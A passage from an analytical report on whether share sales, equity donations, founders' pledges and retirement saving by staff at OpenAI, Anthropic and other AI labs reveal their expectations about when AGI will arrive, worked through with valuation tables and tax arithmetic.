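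In December 2024, OpenAI guaranteed current staff the chance to sell up to $10 million in shares each, but guaranteed former staff only $2 million. Goldman pointed out that Dario and Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, who had left OpenAI to found Anthropic, seemed to qualify under the new rules. Anthropic wouldn't comment on whether any of its employees took part. If its founders did sell, it was most likely because they preferred to bet on their own company, not because they doubted AGI was near.

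### The case that insiders sold at the top

A sceptic can still make a good case from the October 2025 sale. The sellers had worked at OpenAI for years, and many must have known things about its finances and unreleased models that the buyers did not. The company had never made a profit, yet its valuation had risen from $300 billion to $500 billion within months. According to Clark (2025), in *OpenAI staffers to sell $6 billion in stock to SoftBank, other investors*, outside investors couldn't sell in this round. All $6.6 billion of shares therefore came from current and former staff. About 75 of them sold the maximum OpenAI allowed, $30 million each, which is far more than anyone needs for a house, college fees and a comfortable retirement. If they thought OpenAI would build AGI in three years and become many times more valuable, they gave up a much larger sum to get cash early.

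This argument is about the value of OpenAI's stock, so it bears on AGI only if AGI would make OpenAI's shareholders rich. That was less certain than usual at the time, because OpenAI was still negotiating the restructuring that removed the limit on what investors and employees could earn. Staff who expected AGI also had less reason to keep their shares in the earlier sales, because the limit would have applied to them in the outcomes where OpenAI did best.

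The two-year holding rule explains much of the timing. Employees who received their first stock in early 2023 couldn't sell any of it before 2025, so October was many people's first chance to sell. The rule also makes the sellers a poor sample of OpenAI's staff. In December 2024, about 400 current and former employees were eligible to sell, and the company employed more than 2,000 people, so at least four-fifths of current staff couldn't sell. But the rule doesn't explain why an employee would sell $30 million of stock rather than $5 million.

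Tax bills are a weaker explanation for sales by OpenAI staff than for sales by employees at many other start-ups, who may owe tax before they can sell. Employees who reported their OpenAI units as worth $0 when they were granted would normally owe most of the tax only when they sold, so they didn't need to sell to pay it. At an assumed combined rate of 37%, a person who sold $30 million of old units would pay about $11 million in tax and keep $19 million. Some holders of other kinds of stock may well have needed cash for tax, but that probably doesn't explain many of the sales at the cap.

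Concentration risk explains the large sales much better. An early employee might have $100 million of OpenAI stock and $1 million of other savings. If she sells the maximum of $30 million and pays tax at the same rate, she has about $20 million outside OpenAI and $70 million in it, so nearly four-fifths of her wealth still depends on one company. Tom sold more than half his stock despite expecting a 60% gain, and the same reasoning might make her want to sell much more. The sceptic is right that she doesn't need $30 million to live well, but she would still be taking a very large risk with the rest of her wealth.

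If the sellers had inside knowledge that the price was too high, it has served them badly so far. OpenAI's valuation rose after every priced sale before August 2026:

| Sale | Valuation at that sale | Valuation at the next priced sale | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| April to June 2023 | $27bn | $86bn | 3.2 times |
| November 2023 to March 2024 | $86bn | $157bn | 1.8 times |
| December 2024 | $157bn | $300bn | 1.9 times |
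| Summer 2025 | $300bn | $500bn | 1.7 times |
| October 2025 | $500bn | $852bn | 1.7 times |

The last column somewhat overstates what sellers missed, because a company's valuation also rises when it issues new shares for cash. In March 2026, investors valued OpenAI at $730 billion before their $122 billion investment. On that basis, the October sellers missed a gain of at most about 46%, or nearly $14 million on a $30 million sale. The latest price is also less reliable than the others, because OpenAI was the buyer in August and reused the March valuation.

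OpenAI's share price rose after staff sold, which counts against the idea that they could see a peak coming. The rise doesn't show that they expected AGI or that they were foolish to sell. The clearest example is SoftBank's $1 billion purchase in the summer of 2025. The staff who sold to SoftBank accepted a valuation of $300 billion, and by early September OpenAI was offering their colleagues a sale at a valuation of $500 billion. At that price, the same shares would have brought them around $1.7 billion.

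## Share sales by staff at Anthropic and other labs

Anthropic staff have had fewer chances to sell than OpenAI staff. In the one large sale before the company listed, they sold less than buyers wanted, and some commentators took this as a sign of conviction.

| Date | Occasion | Valuation | What staff could sell | Amount sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Buyback by Anthropic | $61.5bn | 20% of their holding, up to $2m | – |
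| February to April 2026 | Tender offer to outside investors | $350bn | – | less than $6bn |
| November 19, 2026 | First day of trading | about $1.5tn | 10% of their locked-up shares | – |

In the 2025 buyback, people with less than $10 million of stock could sell up to 20% of it, and everyone else could sell up to $2 million. Someone with $4 million could therefore sell $800,000, while someone with $50 million could sell only 4%. An early employee with that much stock would have kept nearly the same exposure to the company whether she sold the maximum or nothing.

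An employee who sold $2 million of stock in the buyback gave up shares worth as much as $11 million by the following February. Employees could work this out when the next offer came, and it may have made some of them reluctant to sell again.

### The 2026 tender offer

In February 2026 Anthropic raised $30 billion from investors and arranged for staff to sell shares at the same price to outside buyers, who had $6 billion ready. Caproasia gives the company's valuation in the staff sale as both $350 billion and $380 billion, and the higher figure includes the $30 billion of new cash. Some investors ended up with fewer shares than they had planned to buy. According to Inshorts' *Anthropic tender offer falls short as employees hold onto shares*, which summarises Bloomberg's reporting, current and former employees wanted to keep more of their shares ahead of the IPO.

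That is the only direct evidence of motive, and it points to the listing rather than to AGI. Anthropic was already planning to list in 2026. By March the press was reporting an October date, and by April investors were reportedly offering to invest at a valuation of $800 billion, about twice the valuation in the tender. It isn't clear whether staff had to decide before those offers became known. If they knew about the offers, the lower tender price was reason enough not to sell, whatever they believed about AGI.

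Anthropic's business was also growing very fast. Whalesbook's *Anthropic Sale Held at $350B Valuation as Employees Keep Shares, Eye IPO* attributes employees' decision to keep their shares to "strong confidence in Anthropic's future", and cites run-rate revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) of $19 billion and then $30 billion by April. The tender price stayed the same. At $380 billion, a buyer was paying 20 times the lower revenue figure but less than 13 times the higher one, so the shares were getting cheaper relative to sales while staff were deciding whether to sell.

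To see how far ordinary optimism can go, give the same choice to Tom, the hypothetical engineer with $2 million in cash and $10 million in stock. He has no opinion about AGI. He thinks there is a 70% chance that the stock will double by the listing and a 30% chance that it will halve. If every doubling of his wealth is worth the same to him, he should choose the amount x to leave in stock, in millions of dollars, that maximises

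0.7 ln(12 + x) + 0.3 ln(12 − 0.5x)

The best value is x = 13.2, which is more than he owns, so he sells nothing. His expected gain is 55%, slightly less than the 60% in the earlier example, where he sold more than half his stock. He keeps it all this time because he thinks a loss is less likely and would be smaller. If he thought doubling and halving were equally likely, he would sell $4 million.

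Suppose a colleague with the same finances expects AGI in 2029. She doesn't expect it before October 2026 either, so until the listing her choice, like Tom's, depends on what investors will pay in the autumn. Her timeline gives her a reason to hold if she thinks investors will soon agree with her and push the price up, and a reason to sell if she wants to enjoy the money before AGI.

Suppose, hypothetically, that 75% of staff with short timelines held back shares and 70% of other staff did. The likelihood ratio would be about 1.07, so learning that someone held back shares would raise the probability that they have short timelines from 50% to 52%.

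Many of the employees who kept their shares may well have believed in AGI. Some may also have been keeping shares to donate under Anthropic's matching scheme. But the coming listing and the company's growth are enough to explain the shortfall in sales, and both would have given employees a reason to hold their shares whether or not they believed in AGI.

Employees who waited to sell did very well, because in late May Anthropic raised another $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*. The table shows the estimated change in value of $1 million of stock that an employee kept out of the tender.

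| Date | Price | Value of the stock |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Tender price | $1.0m |
| Late May 2026 | $965bn funding round | $2.4m |
| November 19, 2026 | $83 in the IPO | $3.4m |
| December 2, 2026 | $111.78 on the market | $4.5m |

The May figure compares the company's value before that round's new cash ($900 billion) with its value after February's ($380 billion). The later figures also rely on *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026), whose numbers imply a price of about $58 a share before the listing, presumably from the May round.

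### What insiders could sell at the listing

While preparing to go public, Anthropic discussed making every employee sell shares through a 10b5-1 plan. The Standard's *Anthropic mulls mandatory employee stock trading plans after IPO The Information reports* says the plans would set the price, timing and amount of sales, and that it was unclear whether the company had reached a decision. If Anthropic did adopt the rule, an employee's plan would be better evidence of her beliefs than any one sale, though outsiders would not normally see it. An instruction to sell 2,000 shares a month at any price would look like routine diversification, whereas an instruction to sell only above $300 would suggest that she expects something dramatic.

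The company was also considering lock-ups longer than the usual 180 days, as The Standard's *Anthropic plans to publicly unveil IPO prospectus after Labor Day* reported. It settled on a schedule with different terms for different holders. Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026) gives the percentages from the final prospectus:

| Holders | Could sell at the listing | Next release |
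|---|---|---|
| Employees, former employees, consultants, and directors and officers who aren't founders | 10% of their locked-up shares from the first trade, up to 315 million in total | 35% after the 2026 results |
| Larger holders | None | 1.8% from December 15, 2026 |
| The seven founders | 3,378,378 shares each, in the offering itself | 29% about 180 days after the listing |

Tangermann ties the founders' 29% to the publication of first-quarter results, which should come out at about the same time. Lee (2026), in *앤트로픽 상장 구조, 보호예수 해제 전에 읽을 숫자 5개*, found that published summaries of the other dated releases agree on December 15 and the two January dates but not on the next date.

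If 315 million shares are 10% of the first group's holdings, the group has about 3.15 billion shares, worth $261 billion at $83 each. The 35% release would then let the group sell about 1.1 billion of them, so other people must own roughly a third of the 1.7 billion shares that become saleable that day.

These totals may not match the equity that staff could sell, which matters for calculating take-up. *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (Compton, 2026) relays an estimate that employees together hold $232 billion of equity. The options and other awards that staff held at the listing come to about $235 billion at $83 a share, after subtracting the cost of exercising the options. The two numbers are close enough to suggest that the $232 billion includes unvested awards, which employees can't sell, and leaves out shares that staff already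 owned, some of which they may have sold.

The first day was nevertheless the largest chance to sell that any AI lab's staff had yet received. The 315 million shares were worth about $26 billion at $83, so selling a quarter of them would have matched OpenAI's October 2025 sale. Little is known about how many they sold. MarketWatch reports that 857 million shares changed hands that day. If every eligible insider had sold the full 10% on the market, their shares would have made up 37% of the volume, so insiders could have sold none, some or all of the shares they were allowed to sell.

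By November 26, none of Anthropic's eight officers and directors had reported selling on the open market. There is no figure for how much employees and consultants sold on the first day or since.

One director, Chris Liddell, bought 60,240 shares at $83, for just under $5 million. Insider purchases are usually better evidence of confidence than sales, but almost anyone offered shares at this price would have been glad to take them, whatever they thought about AGI. Investors had ordered about six times as many shares as were on offer, and futures prices on the morning of the listing pointed to a 25% gain over the offer price (Dina, 2026, *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*).

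The stock then moved so much that the price an employee got depended mostly on which day she sold. It opened at $111.50, and the company was briefly worth $2 trillion. The stock first fell below its $83 IPO price on November 24 (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time*). It closed at $82.79 the next day and at $111.78 on December 2, slightly above its opening price. An engineer who sold 10,000 shares at the opening received $1,115,000, and a colleague who sold the same number at the close on November 25 received about $287,000 less. That difference is not good evidence of what either of them believed about AGI.

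The next release, after the 2026 results, should be a better test than the tender was. Staff who kept their shares in early 2026 to wait for the listing will no longer have that reason to hold them, but those who expect AGI to make Anthropic many times more valuable will still have a reason to keep theirs. Low take-up of the 35% would therefore be stronger evidence than the shortfall in the tender, although some people will be selling to pay tax and others will have pledged shares to charity. Outsiders won't know the take-up unless Anthropic or a broker publishes the figures.

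### The founders' sales

Each of the seven founders sold 3,378,378 shares for about $280 million before fees and tax. Two days after the stock first fell below its offer price, Novaknown pointed out that the founders had locked in a price that buyers at the opening never got. Tangermann went further, writing that they seemed to have seen "the writing on the wall".

One fact in the critics' favor is that Anthropic's founders sold shares in its offering, while existing shareholders did not sell in the year's other big technology listings, those of SpaceX and Cerebras. 杨 (2026) notes in *Anthropic 七名联合创始人拟在 IPO 中各套现 2.5 亿美元* that the founders' 23.6 million shares were the only ones sold by existing holders in Anthropic's offering.

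But $280 million was a very small part of what they owned. Press estimates valued the founders' pledge to give away 80% of their equity at $112 billion, which implies total holdings of about $140 billion, or $20 billion each. Varghese (2026), in *Who are the seven founders worth nearly $20b each after Anthropic’s IPO?*, puts the total at $139 billion. On either figure, each founder sold about 1.4%. Share counts give the same answer, since each had about 240 million shares before the sale and about 237 million after it. (凤凰网's *Anthropic七位创始人IPO套现近20亿美元，售股后仍保持公司控制权* (2026) says they kept 239 to 242 million, which looks like the number before the sale and would barely change the percentage.)

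If the founders intend to keep their pledge, they would each have about $4 billion for themselves, and $280 million is 7% of that. The pledge is voluntary and they can withdraw it, so the figure is still 1.4% for any founder who doesn't intend to keep it.

The founders each appear to have settled on selling $250 million of stock and then converted that sum into shares. When Anthropic published the planned sale on November 10, it expected a price between $70 and $78. Each founder planned to sell 3,378,378 shares, which is what $250 million buys at the midpoint of $74, to the nearest share. The price then rose to $83 and the number of shares stayed the same, which gave each of them another $30 million.

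The seven founders all sold the same number of shares, so the sale is poor evidence about any one founder's beliefs. They are unlikely to have the same views on AGI, spending plans and attitudes to risk. Much as with a sale cap, a founder who wanted $260 million in cash would look the same as one who would have liked to sell half of their holdings.

The founders could not have been reacting to a fall in the stock, because they announced the sale nine days before trading began and the price was fixed by the morning of the listing. By December 2, each founder would have received $97 million more for the same shares. Two weeks of prices are too few to show whether $83 was a good price, and the claim that the founders sold just in time was based on even fewer.

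Defenders can't infer much from the 98.6% the founders kept, either. The founders couldn't have sold it all at the listing without alarming the investors they were trying to attract, and the lock-up now prevents them from selling more until about May 2027. A founder who privately thought the company was overvalued would still have good reason to sell a little, keep the rest and wait. Keeping control is less of a reason for them to hold stock than it is for many founders, because a single special share carries 50.1% of the vote however much ordinary stock they own.

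The lock-up conflicts with believing both Anthropic's March 2025 forecast of powerful AI by early 2027, taken literally, and that money would become useless soon afterwards. A founder who believed both should have tried to cash out far more than 1.4% while money could still buy something. The seven founders evidently didn't, or couldn't. Their sales are consistent with expecting powerful AI on schedule and thinking that their shares will be worth even more afterwards, but also with having less confidence in the date than the company's forecast suggested.

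The amounts the founders raised are also small compared with ordinary movements in the stock. Between November 25 and December 2, the value of each founder's remaining shares rose by almost $7 billion, about 25 times what each had raised in the offering.

### Take-up at Anthropic and OpenAI

The figures can't be used to rank the labs by how much equity their staff keep, even though Anthropic's undersubscribed tender seems to fit Jacob Coxon's impression that its staff take the stakes of AI more seriously than OpenAI's staff do.

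| Sale | Upper limit | Amount sold | Take-up | Fraction of the company sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, December 2024 | $1.6bn | about $1.5bn | 94% | 1.0% |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | $10.3bn | $6.6bn | 64% | 1.3% |
| Anthropic, early 2026 | $6bn | less than $6bn | below 100% | below 1.7% |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | – | about $7bn | – | 0.8% |

The limits in the table measure different things. Anthropic's $6 billion was the money that buyers had ready, while the $10.3 billion was a ceiling that OpenAI had raised from $6 billion. If OpenAI had kept the lower ceiling, people would have described its October 2025 sale as oversubscribed. Anthropic's staff could also have sold less than buyers wanted and still have sold a larger share of their company than OpenAI's staff did. Selling $4.6 billion would have matched the 1.3% that OpenAI's staff sold in October 2025 and left buyers with $1.4 billion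 unspent.

The circumstances of the sales also differed. Anthropic's staff expected a listing within the year, and investors were soon bidding well above the tender price. OpenAI's staff had no prospect of a listing soon in October 2025. By August 2026 a listing was possible but uncertain, and Anthropic was worth more than OpenAI. OpenAI's staff sold about $7 billion in shares.

That last contrast is mildly informative. If a belief in AGI were the main thing keeping people from selling, news about how fast AI is improving should have made staff at both labs more inclined to hold. But the outlook for the two companies' shares had diverged by then, and staff seem to have sold where the outlook was worse. If OpenAI's staff sold because they expected Anthropic to build AGI first, their sales reflected which company they expected to win, not when they expected AGI.

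### Staff at xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

Staff at Elon Musk's xAI now work inside SpaceX, which listed in June 2026 with staggered lock-ups. The value of their shares depends on rockets and satellite internet as well as AI. The stock opened 11% above its offer price but fell below it about a month later, which gave staff who could not yet sell some reason to worry that was unrelated to AGI. An xAI engineer who sells as soon as she can may just not want her savings in a rocket company. As at Anthropic, ordinary employees' trades go unreported, and any total for SpaceX insiders would combine sales by a few AI researchers with sales by many people who build rockets.

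Google DeepMind and Meta pay their researchers partly in publicly traded stock. Staff can sell vested shares whenever the company's trading rules allow, usually with no cap, and don't have to wait for a tender offer. As a result, there are no tender totals for reporters to uncover, and there is no public record of what the researchers sell.

In principle, the choices of DeepMind staff should be easier to interpret than those of staff at private labs. They don't have to wait for an IPO or the end of a lock-up before selling their Alphabet shares. Restricted stock units in a listed company are normally taxed as pay when they vest, whether or not the employee sells. An engineer who sells on the same day owes little or no further tax and has in effect received a cash bonus. If she keeps the shares, she is in the same position as someone who took the bonus in cash and bought Alphabet stock with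 it.

Many people who keep such shares probably never decided to, like the Vanguard savers who left everything in the default fund. Alphabet is also a weak bet on AGI. Most of its income comes from advertising, and a company already worth trillions of dollars can't grow a hundredfold as easily as a start-up can. It also owns about 14% of Anthropic, so an engineer who keeps her Alphabet stock has a few cents of every dollar invested in one of her own lab's main competitors.

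Alphabet's stock offers a cleaner comparison than OpenAI's or Anthropic's, because DeepMind researchers receive the same shares as Google Maps engineers, under similar rules. The firm that administers Alphabet's stock plan could compare how long people of the same age, pay and country in each group keep their shares after vesting. If the researchers kept theirs much longer, neither tax nor a coming IPO could explain the difference, though greater confidence in Alphabet still could.

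## Donations and pledges of equity

Some lab employees give away part of their stock instead of selling or keeping it. Anthropic's staff have pledged billions of dollars of stock, and the company adds up to three shares for every one that an employee gives. Such a generous match attracts people with all sorts of views about AGI, so a gift may not reveal more about those views than a sale does, even though the donor gets no cash for it.

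### How Anthropic's match works

The terms of Anthropic's donation match depend on when an employee joined. Employees who joined by the end of 2024 can give up to half of their equity grant, and Anthropic adds three shares for each one they give. Later hires can give up to a quarter, matched one to one. akrolsmir noted in the forum post *akrolsmir's shortform* that Anthropic's careers page began advertising only the smaller match.

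Suppose Tom's lab has the same scheme and all of his $10 million of stock comes from an early grant. He can give $5 million, the lab adds $15 million, and charities get $20 million. A colleague hired in 2025 with the same amount of stock can give $2.5 million, the lab adds $2.5 million, and charities get $5 million.

The stock usually goes to a donor-advised fund, so the employee can't take it back but can choose the charities years later. Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Pre-IPO DAF Transfers* (2026) treats the pledged shares as already permanently transferred. Faisal writes in *Anthropic's Record IPO Could Route $156 Billion to Charity* (2026) that employees have yet to fulfil their pledges. Both could be right if a pledge binds the employee before the shares move.

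Canelakes (2026) reports in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that about half of Anthropic's staff take part in its equity pledge program. Faisal, citing the news site TechCrunch, writes that the company has reserved more than 550 million shares for pledges made before September 30. From that number, TechCrunch estimated that staff had pledged about $23 billion of their own stock, at roughly $95 a share, and that the company's match would add $53 billion.

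The $23 billion estimate depends on a guess about who pledged. If every donor had three-to-one matching, the 550 million matching shares would mean that staff pledged 183 million of their own, worth $17 billion. Staff would have pledged 550 million shares, worth $52 billion, if every donor had one-to-one matching.

TechCrunch's estimate comes to about 242 million shares, or 8% of the 3.15 billion that staff and other insiders, excluding the founders, seem to have held at the listing. If the participants own half of those shares, they are giving away about 15% of their holdings on average, which is below the limit for either group. Most participants evidently don't give the maximum, though someone who expected her shares to be useless to her after 2029 would have good reason to.

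The accounts show a much smaller cost. Weinberg reported in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* a non-cash expense of more than $660 million for October 2025 to March 2026. If Anthropic valued each share at about $24, roughly the February price, the expense covers about 27 million shares, a twentieth of the number it has reserved. It may cover more, since the company was worth less in late 2025. At the offer price, 27 million shares were worth $2.2 billion.

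### The price of giving away $1 million

A Californian in the top tax brackets who sells $1 million of stock that she bought for almost nothing and has owned for more than a year owes about 37% in tax, according to Longterm Wiki: 20% in federal capital gains tax, 3.8% in federal tax on investment income, and 13.3% to California. Those are the correct top rates for such a sale, and they leave her with $629,000. If she donates the stock instead, nobody pays tax on the gain.

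| What she does with the stock | Charities receive | She gives up | Cost to her of each $1 that charities receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives it under the three-to-one match | $4m | $629,000 | 16 cents |
| Gives it under the one-to-one match | $2m | $629,000 | 31 cents |
| Gives it without a match | $1m | $629,000 | 63 cents |
| Sells it and gives the cash | $629,000 | $629,000 | $1 |

These costs ignore the tax deduction for the gift, which can save the donor up to $350,000 in federal tax on $1 million of stock. With the full deduction, the three-to-one donor would pay 7 cents for each dollar that charities receive. But she would need an income of more than $3.3 million to use the full deduction in one year, because gifts of appreciated stock can offset at most 30% of income. She can carry any unused deduction forward for up to five years.

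Donating shares costs some employees more, because it doesn't cancel the income tax they may owe for exercising their stock options. A gift could leave them with a tax bill and no cash to pay it.

The match is still a very good deal for most people who want to support any charity. Longterm Wiki gives the example of an employee who can send $2 million to her old university by giving up $500,000 of stock. She could find that attractive without having any opinion about AI. A colleague who expects AGI in 2029 and wants to fund safety research would accept for different reasons, and a list of participants wouldn't show which of them expects AGI soon.

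If a survey found more givers among staff with short timelines, that result would also be hard to interpret. Longterm Wiki assumes that early employees take part more often, partly because they have better terms and partly because more of them have ties to effective altruism, a movement that urges people to give where a dollar does the most good. Many effective altruists also worry about AI, so giving and short timelines could be correlated at Anthropic even if nobody's timeline affected their giving.

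### The founders' 80%

The founders' pledge, worth about $112 billion at the offer price, is larger and much looser. Anthropic wrote in its prospectus that each of the seven founders had pledged to "dedicate 80% of their personal equity" to philanthropy, according to Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*. The company doesn't match the pledges, which it describes in the prospectus as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The founders have set no date and named no recipients. They could give to charities directly or put the shares in private foundations or donor-advised funds.

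The pledge sets no deadline, so a founder could keep it by signing over her shares in 2027 or by leaving them to charity in 2070. Dario Amodei's stated reason doesn't imply a deadline either. In the January 2026 essay where he set out the pledge, he worried about "a level of wealth concentration that will break society". If AI makes the largest fortunes grow faster than everyone else's, someone with that worry might have more reason to give after AGI than before.

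Other rich people's promises give some reason to expect delay. Signatories of the Giving Pledge, which began in 2010, promise to give away at least half of their wealth. Longterm Wiki reports that only 8 of the 22 who have died met that target, and that the original signatories still living are 166% richer than in 2010, after inflation. David Callahan, who edits Inside Philanthropy, said in Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* that the very rich often give little at first because they are busy. He expects Anthropic's founders to follow through "eventually", since few people would want to leave a child $14 billion. His prediction is about their character, but a founder who was sure that money could influence AI only until 2029 would also have to give by then.

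The lock-up would delay giving even by a founder who wanted to donate quickly, and Canelakes writes that part of it could last until November 2027. But each founder also has roughly $176 million from the share sale, after tax at the rates above, and can give that money away now. How quickly they do so will be better evidence of urgency than the pledge.

### Gifts by OpenAI staff

Some people who reached the cap in October 2025 put their leftover shares into donor-advised funds, so OpenAI's rules must have let at least some holders donate private stock. Neither The Currency nor MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Share Sale Makes Hundreds of Employees Multi-Millionaires* mentions a company match. Without one, a donor would give up 63 cents for each dollar charities receive, four times as much as an early Anthropic employee would.

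These gifts cost donors more than matched ones, so they are better evidence of generosity, but tax explains their timing well. A person with $30 million of income from the sale could deduct up to $9 million of donated stock that year, saving around $3 million in federal and state tax. The same gift in a year without a sale would save her far less that year. Because of the sale cap, these donors also couldn't sell their remaining shares in October at any price, so they were choosing between giving the shares away and keeping them, probably until the next sale or a listing.

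### Reputation, votes and watchdogs

Critics suspect the founders of less generous motives, since a revocable promise costs them nothing until they keep it and earns them good press in the meantime. This is a fair objection to treating their pledge as proof of sincerity, but it applies less to gifts by ordinary employees, who mostly give without publicity and can't get the shares back.

A second suspicion is that donations keep stock with holders who won't vote against management or sell. Anthropic makes its matching donations in Class N shares, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). Anthropic says in its prospectus that these shares carry almost no voting rights, but generally become voting shares when sold to an unconnected buyer. The founders have little need for charities' votes, because their special share already gives them a majority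 on most matters.

Sataua adds that a founder can give away 98% of his ordinary stock and still have a say in how the special share votes. This answers the charge about votes, but it also means the founders would give up very little power by keeping their pledge. The charge about selling is harder to dismiss, since a fund that holds its shares for years slightly supports the price.

The more serious worry is that employees will fund the groups meant to watch their company. Holden Karnofsky, who led work on the latest version of Anthropic's safety policy, has pointed out that staff could become a major source of donations for nonprofits that might review the company. Transformer reports that METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, takes no money from AI companies, their executives or people it works with directly on major risk decisions. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, accepts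 money from large labs.

Leif Wenar, a Stanford philosopher and critic of effective altruism, sees the same risk but would welcome staff spending their money on improving their own industry, because they know it so well. An employee might fund a friendly reviewer because she expects AGI in 2029 and wants to make AI safer before then, but she might also do it without that expectation, to protect the value of her shares.

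### Giving now or later when time seems short

A donor who thinks her money can help only before AGI has to give it away much faster than the law requires. US law generally requires private foundations to distribute about 5% of their assets a year, and donor-advised funds have no minimum payout. Suppose a donor puts stock in a donor-advised fund in 2027 and expects AGI at the end of 2029. If she pays out 5% of what remains each year and the stock doesn't grow, charities will have received 14% of the money when AGI arrives. To get 90% to them by then, she would have to pay out more than half of what remains each year.

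A slow payout doesn't rule out fairly short timelines. In the spending model mentioned earlier, the recommended rate is also 5% a year for donors who see an even chance of AGI within a decade. Only donors confident of a much earlier date would give clearly faster than a foundation that pays the legal minimum.

Even employees who expect AGI soon have reasons to delay donating. An employee who expects AI progress to push up her lab's stock could give more in 2028 than in 2026. She may also know more by then about which dangers are real. And if AI systems become good at research, a dollar might buy several times as much safety work in the last year or two before AGI as it buys now.

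Charities also need time to learn how to spend large sums. Kumar Garg, who runs Renaissance Philanthropy, told Pollard that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard". GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households by phone, has spent months identifying what would keep it from growing quickly. Some of the people it wants to reach have no phone, so it raised money this year to build a supply chain for handsets that cost about $15. An AI safety group would have the harder task of finding researchers.

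The coming wave of gifts is a reason to give early. According to Transformer, Jeff Kaufman, who works on biosecurity, reasons that a donor's money does more good now if a lot of other money will soon flow to the charities she cares about. Suppose a charity will get $3 million from other people this year and $15 million in 2028, and each doubling of its budget does the same amount of extra good. A small gift this year would then do five times as much good as the same gift in 2028.

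Two employees with identical AGI timelines could easily make different choices about when to donate because they disagree about how much money their colleagues will give. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a donor expects her stock to double by 2028 and each dollar to buy four times as much research by then. Waiting until 2028 would make her gift eight times as useful if AGI hasn't arrived and worthless if it has, so she should wait if she sees more than a 12.5% chance that it hasn't. If she also expects other donors' money to make each dollar one-fifth as useful, waiting would make her gift only 1.6 times as useful, and she should wait only if she puts that chance above 62.5%.

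Donors may also change their minds. Émile Torres, another critic of effective altruism quoted in Transformer, points to "value drift" among people who once meant to give. An employee who worries that her own values will drift can put her shares in a donor-advised fund early, which commits the money to charity but lets her decide later when to spend it. An untouched account may therefore belong to someone who gave quickly because she feared she would change her mind.

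The causes that donors choose are also a poor guide to their timelines. Peter Singer, a philosopher who has influenced many donors in technology, hopes that AI wealth will go towards ending extreme poverty. A donor who expects AGI to bring plenty for everyone in 2029 has good reason to buy malaria nets in 2027, because they can save children who would otherwise die before then. But someone who never thinks about AGI might buy the same nets. A large gift to AI safety suggests that the donor takes the risk seriously, but she may not expect AGI until 2045.

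### What donors have paid out

Charities are unlikely to have received much of the matched stock yet, because Pollard reports that many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Until then, an unspent pledge isn't evidence of how patient the donor is.

Observers expect AI lab employees to donate their money faster than people who made earlier technology fortunes. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy at the Urban Institute, thinks the sense of "extreme peril" around AI should make these donors act with more urgency, though he finds that few technology executives have given everything away. Adam Nash says AI workers "are giving now". He runs Daffy, which provides donor-advised funds to Anthropic staff, so he has an interest in the claim, and by "giving" he may mean payments into those funds.

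Coefficient Giving, a funder that has directed over $8 billion since 2014, wants to spend faster. In July it raised its commitment to GiveWell, which looks for the most cost-effective charities, to $1 billion. Most of the money it gives away comes from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. They invested early in Anthropic but never worked there, so the pace of Coefficient Giving's spending isn't evidence of what lab employees believe. It announced the increase because it expected much more money for such work in future, which is a reason to spend faster regardless of any view on AGI.

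Company gifts aren't evidence of employees' timelines either. TechCrunch expects $156 billion to reach charity from Anthropic, but over four-fifths of that would come from the company itself, through the match and a separate Public Benefit Fund. Payments can also lag far behind announcements. Canelakes reports that Anthropic promised $50 million to a donor-advised fund for Bay Area nonprofits in November 2026, to be spent through 2027, and that the first grants came to $500,000.

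Political donations are in some ways more revealing, because they receive no match or tax deduction, donor-advised funds can't make them, and candidates usually spend the money within months. Transformer reported that by March 2026, Anthropic employees had given $401,250 to the campaigns of four candidates who support AI safety laws. That is about $75 for each of the company's roughly 5,300 current employees. However, legal limits on gifts to candidates keep the total down, and donors have to give before the election whatever they expect from AI.

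One AI safety researcher said on an online forum that he had given $129,000, more than his 2025 income, to candidates and other political work on AI safety. He may not work at a lab, but his giving is much closer to what we would expect from someone who believes AGI is near. He paid the full cost himself for work that would be done almost at once, and he might have needed the money if AGI took decades.

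Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said in November 2026 that one of Anthropic's founders would soon donate to Trump Accounts, a savings programme for children. Children generally can't withdraw the money before the year they turn 18, so a baby born in 2026 would have to wait until 2044. Someone certain that money will be useless by 2030 would be unlikely to choose such a gift. But the founder may just want good relations with the US government. The amount also isn't known, so the gift can't be compared with what the founder gives to more urgent work.

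## Retirement saving, spending and personal investments

Retirement saving should be easier to interpret than share sales, since most people with a US salary can change what they pay into a 401(k) at almost any time, without waiting for a tender offer. But nobody appears to have published a survey of how AI lab staff save. A few people have described their plans, and most of them didn't work at a lab.

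| Who | Tie to the labs at the time | What they disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Nate Soares, 2025 | None, runs a nonprofit | Doesn't pay into a 401(k) |
| Dan Hendrycks, 2025 | Runs a nonprofit | Doubts that retirement will be normal |
| An alignment researcher, 2022 | Employer not named | Nobody at his workplace pays more than the minimum into a pension |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, early 2024 | OpenAI employee | Expected to need his savings within three years |
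| Avital Balwit, June 2024 | Anthropic employee | Might stop working within five years |
| Several forum users, 2024 | Mostly unknown | Some still save, one regrets it |

The best-known claim comes from Wong's Atlantic article of August 2025, in which Soares explained his empty 401(k) by saying "I just don't expect the world to be around." Tangermann retold the story in *AI Experts No Longer Saving for Retirement* and added that Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, also expected humanity to be gone by the time he retired. But Hendrycks had said only that he expected full automation by then, "if we're around", which is closer to predicting that savings will be unnecessary than to predicting extinction.

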